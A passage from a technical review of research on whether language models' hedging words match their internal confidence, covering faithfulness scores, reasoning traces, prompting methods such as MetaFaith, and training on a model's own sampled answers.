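| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Within-task error also rose slightly for all four, by 0.01 to 0.04. So a prompt can bring a model's wording, as readers interpret it, closer to the model's confidence without making each hedge a more distinct signal. This could happen, for example, if the prompt changes how much the model hedges overall.

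### Translating between words and numbers

Strong models do well when researchers directly test whether they have a stable vocabulary for probability, so the lack of one may not explain the inconsistency. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people had in earlier studies, but gave somewhat higher numbers for words such as "unlikely".

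They also ran a round-trip test, in which a model received a number from 0 to 100 and chose a word for it, then gave a number for that word in a separate query. GPT-5's second number differed from the original by 4.6 points on average. Always answering 50 would miss by 25 points on average, and four of the models, all small, did no better than that.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 probability estimates from an imaginary forecasting system. For each estimate, the models chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its choices followed its own ordering of the phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best model scored 0.78.

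The models did much worse when they had to describe how certain the estimates were. None scored above 0.40, and all of them favored a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The task may partly explain this, because for a probability of about one half, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from about 0.02 to 0.07, so few cases called for "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the choices against the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

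GPT-5 can evidently translate between hedge words and numbers, but its hedges transfer poorly from one kind of question to another. The problem is therefore more likely to be in how it matches hedge words to the spread of its own answers than in its understanding of the words.

The content of a statement may also affect how models use hedge words. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten models how likely a speaker thought a statement was, given the speaker's hedge. Seven gave human-like numbers, but whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that each called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between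 vaccines and autism. If the same thing happens when models hedge their own answers, the confidence that a hedge word typically expresses will vary with the topic.

### What the averages mix together

A hedge's marker internal confidence can change between tasks even if the model uses the hedge in the same way. The invented model above could be following a fixed rule, saying "probably" whenever its confidence is between 0.6 and 1. In that case, its average rises from 0.68 to 0.92 only because its answers about school science are more stable. Yet its errors, 0.13 within tasks and 0.27 across them, are almost the same as GPT-5's 0.11 and 0.26.

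Difficulty does seem to affect the real averages. For eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's internal confidence and the model's accuracy across datasets was 0.6 or higher. A cleaner test of consistency would take answers with the same confidence from different datasets and check whether the model chose the same hedge. Either way, a user who sees only "probably" can't tell whether the model's confidence in the answer is 0.6 or 1.

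An average also hides how much a model's confidence varies when it uses the same hedge. Qwen3-32B had an average confidence of 0.35 when it used "uncertain" on PopQA, but it also used the word for a birthplace that all its samples supported. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, 2024) represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number, which would show this variation.

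The limit of one marker per sentence isn't very restrictive, since three of the models still averaged only about 1.0 to 1.4 hedges per sentence in most cases without it. Working sentence by sentence can also separate a hedge from the claim it qualifies. If a model writes "She was born in 1871. I could be mistaken, though," the method would count the birth year as unhedged and attach the hedge to the second sentence. The extraction step can also pick up words that don't express doubt. In one of GPT-5's answers, it counted "often" in a statement that colder oceans are often more hostile to algae, where the word describes frequency.

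The ten-use minimum keeps averages from resting on one or two sentences, but it removes rare hedges, which may include the most distinctive ones. The main pattern held when Liu and Cohan raised the minimum to 20, 50 or 100 for the five models they checked, but those stricter filters still excluded the rare hedges.

The models also usually answered in one sentence, and in two or three at most. Liu and Cohan turned off extended reasoning where they could and minimized it elsewhere, so the results don't cover hedges that a model uses while working through a problem.

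## Does the mismatch persist in models that reason at length?

The mismatch persists in a different form. Models that reason at length hedge far more than the chatbots of 2024 did, because they write out their false starts and second thoughts. Their hedges still only loosely match what they would write if sampled again.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or trace, before it answers. The training usually includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the trace, the model tries an approach, checks the result, drops that approach and tries another. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" are frequent in these traces but rare in the output of ordinary models.

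### Why the standard score breaks down

The standard score compares an answer with 20 others to the same question. Reasoning traces are harder to compare. One may solve an equation by factoring and another by substitution, so step 12 of the first has no counterpart in the second. Some steps advance the argument while others restate the question, and each step depends on the ones before it.

Confidence also changes as a model reasons. Yoon and colleagues stopped one model's trace at successive points and made the model immediately give an answer and a confidence level. It correctly answered Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer, every time. Its stated confidence rose when it recalled another fact about him, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. A hedge in the middle of such a trace doesn't describe the model's confidence at the end.

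A hedge in a reasoning trace may not describe the model's state when it wrote the hedge. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer from an unfinished trace. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often do so long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's text and from the probes at about the same time. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted strongly, but the results were inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same moment. A "wait" in the text is therefore better evidence that the question was hard for the model than that its confidence fell at that sentence.

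### Scoring a trace step by step

In a 2026 ICML paper, Gani and colleagues split each reasoning trace into steps at its blank lines and apply the usual faithfulness formula to the steps instead of to assertions. They estimate confidence in three ways. The first, prefix-conditioned sampling, keeps the question and all the steps before the one being scored, then samples ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small judge model decides whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and the step's confidence is the share that are consistent. To limit computation, the researchers score at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and last. Results were similar when they scored up to 100 steps.

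Suppose the fifth step of a trace about the engraver is "So she was probably born in 1871". If seven of ten continuations from the first four steps are consistent with it, its confidence is 0.7, which matches "probably" almost exactly. But if the second step confused her with another engraver of the same name, every continuation would inherit the mistake and the confidence could be 1, while 20 fresh answers to the question might disagree. The method measures only how stable a step is given the steps before it, not how stable the answer is when the model starts over.

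One of the paper's examples is a story about a logbook that someone has moved, with a question about where another character would look for it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, answered wrongly in three steps, with a sampled confidence of 1. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a smaller model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, took 147 steps to reach the right answer, with a confidence of 0.54.

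The second estimator, DeepConf, uses token probabilities. At each position, it averages the negative logarithms of the five largest probabilities. Gani and colleagues then divide the average by 8 and cap it at 1. The score is high when one token dominates, because the other four have tiny probabilities, but it is not itself a probability. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the next four share the rest equally, the score is 0.60. If two tokens have 0.495 each and the next three share the rest equally, it is 0.46. The researchers chose the divisor to suit the range of scores in early experiments, so the gap between DeepConf and a judge's rating partly reflects that choice.

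The third, Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), uses the model's hidden states (its internal representations of the text) to find the tokens in a step that relate closely to the previous step. It combines their probabilities into a score for the step, then mixes that with the running score, at 40% new and 60% old. A low-scoring step therefore also lowers the running score at later steps. If the first step scores 0.5 and the next two score 1, the running scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.82.

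Gemini 2.5 Flash rates the decisiveness of each step as a whole. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 with survey averages for hedges in short answers and at 0.63 with human ratings of longer texts, but neither comparison used reasoning steps. One example in its prompt gives a pair of questions a rating of 0.011. A judge that followed this example would rate "What if x is negative?" as extremely indecisive, even if the model was about to answer it.

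### Scores on five sets of problems

The study covers seven models and five datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), HLE (expert questions in many fields), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). Only DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B went through the full set of tests. The other five models were used to compare training methods. The table shows results when the models were not asked to hedge. Its last three columns give cMFG*, the version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model uses.

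| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Sampled confidence | cMFG*, sampling | cMFG*, DeepConf | cMFG*, RCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, MuSR | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
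| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| QwQ-32B, LegalBench | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| QwQ-32B, MuSR | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| QwQ-32B, SuperGPQA | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Gani and colleagues call this moderate faithfulness, which is generous. On HLE, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average decisiveness and average sampled confidence differ by only 0.03, but a score of 0.65 means that the two typically differ by about a third of the scale on a given step. The model hedges about the right amount overall, but largely on the wrong steps.

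Rank correlations support this reading. Across steps, the correlation between decisiveness and sampled confidence was 0.16, compared with 0.21 for RCC and 0.45 for DeepConf. Across whole traces, it was 0.10 for sampled confidence and 0.63 for DeepConf. DeepConf's correlations may be higher partly because of the words themselves. Many continuations are plausible after "maybe", so the token probabilities spread out whether or not the model would reach a different result.

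The choice of estimator affects the scores more than the choice of model or dataset. For one LegalBench trace with an average decisiveness of 0.57, faithfulness was 0.87 under DeepConf, 0.75 under RCC and 0.62 under sampling. The direction of the mismatch also varies with the estimator. Wording was less certain than internal confidence in 65% of cases under RCC and 54% under DeepConf, but under sampling the two directions were about equally common. By contrast, the unprompted chatbots in earlier studies almost always erred by sounding too sure.

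Prompts made little difference to faithfulness, with an average change in cMFG* close to zero under all three estimators. One prompt asked the models to express their own degree of confidence in the trace. Another added a metacognitive system message listing 17 hedges and their probabilities, an approach that had worked on ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the second prompt, while QwQ-32B's hardly changed.

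### Learning to sound hesitant

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants with versions of the same models fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the values before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | cMFG*, RCC | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 | 1,300 → 9,900 |
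| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 | 800 → 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 | 900 → 9,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 | 800 → 8,100 |

The fine-tuned models sounded much less certain, but their internal confidence stayed high. They seem to have picked up the hesitant style of the traces without the uncertainty that would justify it. The loss is smaller than the fall in cMFG* suggests, because flat wording scores well when confidence is always near 0.9, and the original models' high scores don't show that they hedged in the right places. The fine-tuned models also learned by imitating finished traces, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

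Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, did not reproduce the larger model's hedging either. DeepSeek-R1 was less decisive and less confident than its 8-billion-parameter student, although their DeepConf scores on SuperGPQA were almost identical (0.77). The student was also less confident and more decisive than Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base. These differences brought confidence and decisiveness closer together and raised cMFG* on HLE from 0.55 to 0.79. Gani and colleagues say distillation changes internal confidence but not necessarily decisiveness, though both changed in this comparison.

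### Better calibrated but still unfaithful

Other researchers have found that reasoning helps models express confidence more accurately. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six datasets. After answering, each model chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

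One of the larger gains was on trivia questions, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.129 on average. A reasoning model built on the same base reduced this to 0.042 with almost the same accuracy. The ordinary model placed more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. Calibration also improved as the reasoning trace went on, and it worsened when the researchers removed the exploring and backtracking. Two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures in all 16 places in the main tables, so one set is probably a copying error. Dropping one of the two would still leave 27 of 30 comparisons in favor of reasoning.

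Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found a similar improvement in calibration on hard problems, but fine-tuning made it worse on factual questions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces and a third model trained further with reinforcement learning. On AIME, calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.24 with fine-tuning and to 0.18 with reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.62 to 0.70 with fine-tuning and returned to 0.62 with reinforcement learning.

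The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Across two factual datasets, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unattempted, while the two reasoning models left 76 and 63. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, however, had lower calibration error than its ordinary counterpart on both datasets.

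Both studies measure accuracy calibration, which compares stated confidence with correctness, and neither compares wording with the model's own samples. Suppose a model ends every trace with "90% confident" and is right nine times out of ten. It is perfectly calibrated, yet its traces may be full of remarks like "wait, maybe I've made a mistake" at steps it would write the same way every time. Yoon and Zeng scored a confidence level requested at the end, while Gani scored the wording along the way.

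It is less clear how well calibrated reasoning models are in absolute terms. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that they are typically overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement Yoon and colleagues saw within a trace.

### Reading a long trace

People tend to trust an answer more when they can see the reasoning behind it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

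A long reasoning trace tends to be a sign of uncertainty. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark, though the lengths overlapped a great deal. Length can be a strong signal within one kind of problem, with an AUROC of up to 0.965 in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). But it became less reliable for all eight models in that study when the researchers applied it to a different benchmark. Readers need to know how much a model usually writes on a given kind of question to tell whether a trace is long.

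Hedges in a trace carry some information about correctness, even if they match the model's samples poorly. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) divided the number of hedges in a trace by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify". Across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, this ratio predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as a measure based on ten sampled answers. A quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to the right answer. The absence of hedges is thus a better sign of correctness than the length of a trace, at least on multiple-choice questions.

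Users often see only a summary of the trace, and summarizing can remove hedges. In the same study, 35% of the summaries from three commercial models contained no hedges, compared with 18% of the full traces from four open models. The models differ, so summarizing may not be the only cause. When summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast contained no hedges, the answers were still correct 98% and 95% of the time, respectively.

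## How much can prompting improve the match?

Prompts can raise faithfulness scores considerably, but the published results don't show that prompted models hedge more when they are less confident. The best prompts bring average scores to between 0.63 and 0.69, and a model could score as well by hedging moderately regardless of its confidence. Sampling several answers and asking the model to summarize them conveys its uncertainty better, though it takes more computation.

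Prompting needs no training and works even on models whose internals outsiders can't access. Asking a model in one sentence to hedge when it is uncertain helps a little, so researchers have tried longer and more inventive instructions.

### Twelve ways to ask

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues added 12 kinds of instruction to that one-sentence request and tested them on five models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-Mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama3.1-70B-Instruct) and three question sets (PopQA, SelfAware and SimpleQA). With the request alone, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.56 to 0.60. The table shows how much each addition changed the average.

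| Strategy | What the prompt added | Average change | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Four worked examples, two flat and two hedged | +0.03 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Examples with reasoning | The same, with the doubts spelled out | +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.08 |
| Detailed instruction | A claim that the model has a perfect sense of its own certainty | +0.05 | 0.00 to +0.08 |
| Step by step | Answer, reflect on certainty, then reword | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.07 |
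| Two stages | A second message asking for a revised answer | +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.07 |
| Persona | Invent a suitable speaker and answer as that person | +0.02 | 0.00 to +0.05 |
| Personality | Be shy and bashful | −0.01 | −0.04 to +0.04 |
| Reward | A promised reward for wording that matches confidence | +0.05 | +0.04 to +0.07 |
| Metaphor | Be a light bulb that dims when unsure | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.07 |
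| Intent | Consider the purpose of each assertion before making it | +0.04 | +0.01 to +0.07 |
| Filler words | Permission to say "uh" or "I guess" | +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.08 |
| Mood | A story about a recent overconfident mistake | +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.07 |

The worked examples took the most preparation. For each model, Liu and colleagues chose ten answers that all its samples supported and ten with a confidence of 0.75 or less, then rewrote them by hand so that the wording matched the confidence. They drew four of the twenty for each prompt. Only these prompts included any information about the model's measured confidence, and that information covered just four questions other than the one being asked. Using up to 20 examples instead of four helped only marginally, and combining strategies did not help.

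Liu and colleagues conclude that no strategy worked in every setting. Examples with reasoning and the promise of a reward each raised the score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the promise left it unchanged in the last. The gains were small. They were also somewhat inflated, because for most strategies Liu and colleagues tried five to ten wordings and reported the one with the best average on the same questions. None of the 180 scores exceeded 0.70, and a model would get 0.71 by saying "probably" every time.

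Eikema and colleagues also found modest gains from asking models to hedge, using different models and GPT-5 as the judge. PopQA scores for three open models rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.55 and 0.59. Their examples show that prompted hedges can be flawed. Asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, OLMo2 13B named Woody Allen but expressed doubt about whether he had shared the credit, which is a side issue. For *Two of Us*, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb", a source it had apparently not consulted, and added that it could not confirm this with absolute certainty. Without the request to hedge, it had named Bruce Beresford.

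### Telling a model that it knows itself

Liu and colleagues then turned to metacognition, the awareness that people have of their own thinking. Psychologists use "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well a person's confidence tracks their performance. The method, also called MetaFaith, produces prompts that attribute this ability to the model. It has three steps:

1. A researcher writes a master prompt, which asks for ten instructions that would make any model's wording match its confidence. The master prompt includes a description of the strategy to follow.
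2. A strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes the ten instructions.
3. The researcher gives one of them to the model under test as a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. The request to hedge stays in the message itself.

Liu and colleagues tried three prompting strategies. The reflection prompt asks the model to think about its confidence before answering. The self-awareness prompt describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty. The combined prompt adds a list of 17 hedges with their average probabilities from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey.

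One combined prompt tells the model that it has high metacognitive sensitivity and is precisely aware of its own uncertainty. It instructs the model to use phrases in every answer that truthfully reflect its confidence, such as "almost certain" for 0.92, "probably" for 0.69, "about even" for 0.51 and "almost no chance" for 0.07. The prompt does not include the model's actual confidence on the question being asked.

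The table gives cMFG on PopQA for prompts that GPT-4o wrote. Scores for Claude's prompts were within 0.04 of these. As a check, Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that contained the list of hedges but did not mention self-awareness.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-Mini | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to hedge only | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
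| Plus list of hedges | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Plus reflection | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Plus self-awareness | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Plus self-awareness and list | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

With the combined prompts from both generators, the three larger models scored 0.72 to 0.75. Without the self-awareness framing, no model scored above 0.69. The framing does seem to help, but much of the improvement doesn't depend on it. The list alone produced between about half and four-fifths of the full gain, and the framing without the list produced at least as much as the list did. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the framing is crucial therefore seems too strong.

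Across 14 models and ten datasets, average cMFG ranged from 0.63 to 0.69 with the combined prompts, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 with the request to hedge alone. The largest average gain was 0.30 over no request and 0.24 over the request alone. The paper's headline improvement of up to 61% appears to be Tulu3-70B's rise from 0.39 to 0.63.

Some of these gains come from implausibly low starting points. Tulu3-70B began at 0.14 on MMLU and 0.13 on SciQ, scores that are impossible if replies fill all ten confidence bins. Without those two datasets, its gain falls from 0.24 to about 0.19. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.00 to 0.68 on HaluEval. Without that dataset, its average gain falls from 0.12 to 0.06.

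Results for GPT-5 make the size of the gain more uncertain. In the final version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report that it scored 0.70 on PopQA and 0.72 on SimpleQA with the best of their one-sentence requests. In the 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, it scored only 0.50 and 0.52 with a longer MetaFaith prompt. The scoring may have changed between the two papers, so these figures don't prove that the longer prompt did worse.

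### Better-placed hedges, or just more of them?

These gains could come from more hedging rather than better-placed hedging, since wording unrelated to a model's confidence can score up to 0.75 on cMFG. A model that picked one of the 17 phrases in MetaFaith's list at random for each answer would score about 0.66 if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The 14 models also averaged 0.66 with MetaFaith prompts.

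cMFG alone can't distinguish the models' choice of phrases from random choice, though they surely weren't picking at random, since nearly half the phrases describe an answer as probably wrong. Of the 140 scores (14 models on ten datasets), only Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's 0.77 on MMLU and 0.79 on SciQ exceed 0.75. Those two scores could mean that its hedges track its uncertainty, but both datasets are multiple-choice, where bins with few or no answers are likely to distort the score.

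The *MetaFaith* preprint shows that the metacognitive prompts moved wording away from constant certainty, but not whether the hedges went to the answers the model was less sure of. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence across individual answers would help settle this, as would the shuffle test, but the preprint reports correlations only for the simple requests.

In the final version, Liu and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that prompts raise scores by changing how consistently a model answers, because average confidence barely moved. For GPT-4o-Mini on PopQA, it was 0.74 with no request, with the simple request and with a MetaFaith prompt. So the gain must come from the wording, as they argue. However, hedging everything a little more would also change only the wording.

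Liu and Cohan found that metacognitive prompts made a model's hedges harder to tell apart. This also counts against the idea that prompting improves the placement of hedges, because better placement should make them easier to tell apart.

The list of hedges also gives the model part of the scoring key. Four phrases on the list ("probably", "about even", "we doubt" and "little chance") appear in the judge's instructions as scored examples, with nearly the same numbers. This helps a model that has a sense of its confidence but uses words on a different scale from its readers, and it is equally useful to a model with no such sense, because it shows which words the judge will rate as moderate. A prompt telling models to say "about even" every time would have been a useful control, since any method that tracks confidence should beat it.

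### Effects on accuracy and on readers

The prompts did little harm to accuracy. Compared with the simple request to hedge, MetaFaith raised average accuracy for nine of the 14 models, lowered it for four and left one unchanged. The changes ranged from −0.04 to +0.08.

The comparison slightly favors MetaFaith because the simple request lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that the request made models decline questions they had previously answered correctly. In the final version of the paper, models declined about 1% of questions with no request, 7% with the simple request and 2% with MetaFaith. The preprint reported refusal rates of 5% or less in every setting. Fewer refusals are useful because a hedged answer usually gives the user more information than no answer.

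Liu and colleagues also asked three graduate students in natural language processing to compare the simple request with MetaFaith. The students judged 120 examples, ten questions from each of four datasets for each of three models. For each example, they saw three answers produced with each prompt, in random order and without labels, and chose the set that conveyed the model's uncertainty more helpfully and reliably. They chose MetaFaith's answers 83% of the time and agreed closely with one another.

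The result is good evidence that people prefer the wording, but weaker evidence that the wording is faithful. Three answers are too few to measure a model's confidence well. If a model gives 1871 in 60% of its answers about the engraver, 1873 in 25% and 1868 in 15%, three answers will all agree nearly a quarter of the time. The students may also have preferred precise phrases such as "very good chance" to vaguer ones wherever they appeared. They did not compare MetaFaith with the list of hedges alone or with a constant hedge.

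### Showing a model its own samples

Another approach is to give the model the information that these prompts lack. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) had models sample several answers to a question, read them and write a summary meant to describe the whole spread of answers. In the engraver example, the summary might be "She was probably born in 1871, but 1873 is possible and 1868 less so."

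To score such replies, they developed a measure called SelfReflect. It rests on the idea that a perfect summary is as useful as the samples for predicting what the model will say next. If S is the summary, A the sampled answers and B a fresh answer from the same model, the condition is

p(B | S) = p(B | A).

The test is a fill-in-the-blank task. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predicts a hidden word in a fresh answer twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 samples. Suppose the fresh answer is "She was born in 1873" and the year is hidden. If the summary is just "She was born in 1871", the judge will give 1873 almost no probability after reading it, but about a quarter after reading the samples. The score is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over words, fresh answers and questions, so lower is better.

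In 94% of cases, the SelfReflect measure scored a full summary higher than one that left out some possibilities or details, while an ordinary judge model did so in only 48%. When both summaries named all the answers but only one indicated which was more likely, SelfReflect scored that one higher 74% of the time. The measure is therefore better at detecting a missing alternative than a badly chosen hedge.

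Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 ordinary models and four reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of three factual datasets. They compared the greedy answer, the replies to a prompt asking for all possible answers and to one asking the model to reason about the possibilities first, a summary of 10 samples, and a summary of 20. The same model produced the samples and the summary. The table gives scores for seven of the models, multiplied by 1,000. The reasoning models have no separate reasoning prompt because they already reason when asked for all possible answers.

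| Model | Greedy answer | Prompt for all possibilities | Prompt to reason first | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 96 | 105 | – | 91 | 90 |
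| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 103 | 104 | – | 90 | 89 |

Summaries of 20 samples beat the greedy answer for every model except the smallest, where the two tied. These seemingly small gains bring models to about the level of people doing the same task. On one set of questions, summaries that people wrote from Qwen2.5-72B's answers scored 90, and the model's own summaries scored 88.

Prompts that did not use sampling usually did worse than the greedy answer. Prompting a model to reason about the possibilities before answering beat the greedy answer for only three of the 16 ordinary models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Training models for reasoning did not help either.

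To find out why, Kirchhof and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B's reasoned summaries with its samples. The samples contained more than one answer on 46% of questions, where an unhedged reply would hide the disagreement. On another 36%, the samples all agreed but the summary offered alternatives. The summaries therefore expressed doubt that the samples didn't show on about two-thirds of the questions the model answered consistently. The model seems to have listed answers that are plausible in general instead of those it would actually give. The task differed from MetaFaith's, but the result is direct evidence that at least some prompts produce hedges in the wrong places.

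Summaries of samples also included the correct answer more often, with a judge finding it in 76.0% of them on Natural Questions, compared with 71.3% of greedy answers. Some of this gain is expected because a reply that names several answers has more chances to include the right one. SelfReflect doesn't penalize length, and Kirchhof and colleagues point out that pasting 50 samples together would probably get an excellent score, so they recommend reporting the length of replies too. Greedy answers averaged 105 characters, and summaries of 20 samples averaged 219.

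In ordinary models, the greedy answer took an average of 1.56 seconds, a summary of 10 samples took 3.65 seconds, and a summary of 20 took 4.50 seconds. In reasoning models, the time rose from 1.96 seconds for the greedy answer to 8.57 seconds with 20 samples. The time rose much less than twentyfold, presumably because the samples can run in parallel, but the provider still has to generate 20 answers that the user never sees. Ten samples scored nearly as well as 20 for most models, so a provider could generate half as many with little loss.

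## Can a model learn faithful hedging from its own samples?

A model can learn faithful hedging from its own samples to a useful degree, at least for short factual questions. A developer can sample the model once, add hedges that match its uncertainty to the answers, and train it on the result, which avoids sampling again for every question. Models trained this way hedge on roughly the right answers. However, one of them also describes about a third of its answers to hard questions as "impossible".

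### From ten samples to a training set

Eikema and colleagues call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It needs a list of questions but no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. It has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question from the model's unmodified probabilities.
2. Compare each answer with the other nine, using a small model trained to detect contradictions. The share that do not contradict it is its confidence.
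3. Look up the hedge for that confidence in a fixed table.
4. Add the hedge to the answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on the hedged answers.

Each answer's confidence estimate excludes the answer itself, since including it would raise the estimates, most of all for answers that came up only once. With nine other samples, confidence can take only ten values, so the table reduces to a count.

| Other samples that don't contradict the answer | Confidence range | Hedge |
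|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 0 to 0.10 | "Impossible" |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.20 | "Almost impossible" |
| 2 | 0.20 to 0.30 | "Unlikely" |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.40 | "Somewhat doubtful" |
| 4 | 0.40 to 0.55 | "Possible" |
| 5 or 6 | 0.55 to 0.70 | "Likely" |
| 7 | 0.70 to 0.80 | "Quite likely" |
| 8 | 0.80 to 0.90 | "Very likely" |
| 9 | 0.90 to 1 | "Certain" |

Eikema and colleagues based the ranges on *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), a review that pooled 21 studies of the probabilities people attach to 35 phrases. On average, people took "impossible" to mean 7% and "definite" to mean 95%. For 29 of the phrases, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain.

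Suppose a model's ten answers about the engraver include 1871 six times, 1873 three times and 1868 once. Each answer's confidence is the share of the other nine that agree with it. That share is 5/9, or 0.56, for 1871, so its hedge is "likely". It is 2/9 for 1873, which becomes "unlikely", and zero for 1868, which becomes "impossible". All ten answers, with these hedges, become training examples.

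Eikema and colleagues tried two ways of adding the hedge. In the interwoven version, another language model rewrites the answer to include it, as in "It is likely that she was born in 1871". In the appended version, a short sentence follows the unchanged answer, as in "She was born in 1871. It is likely."

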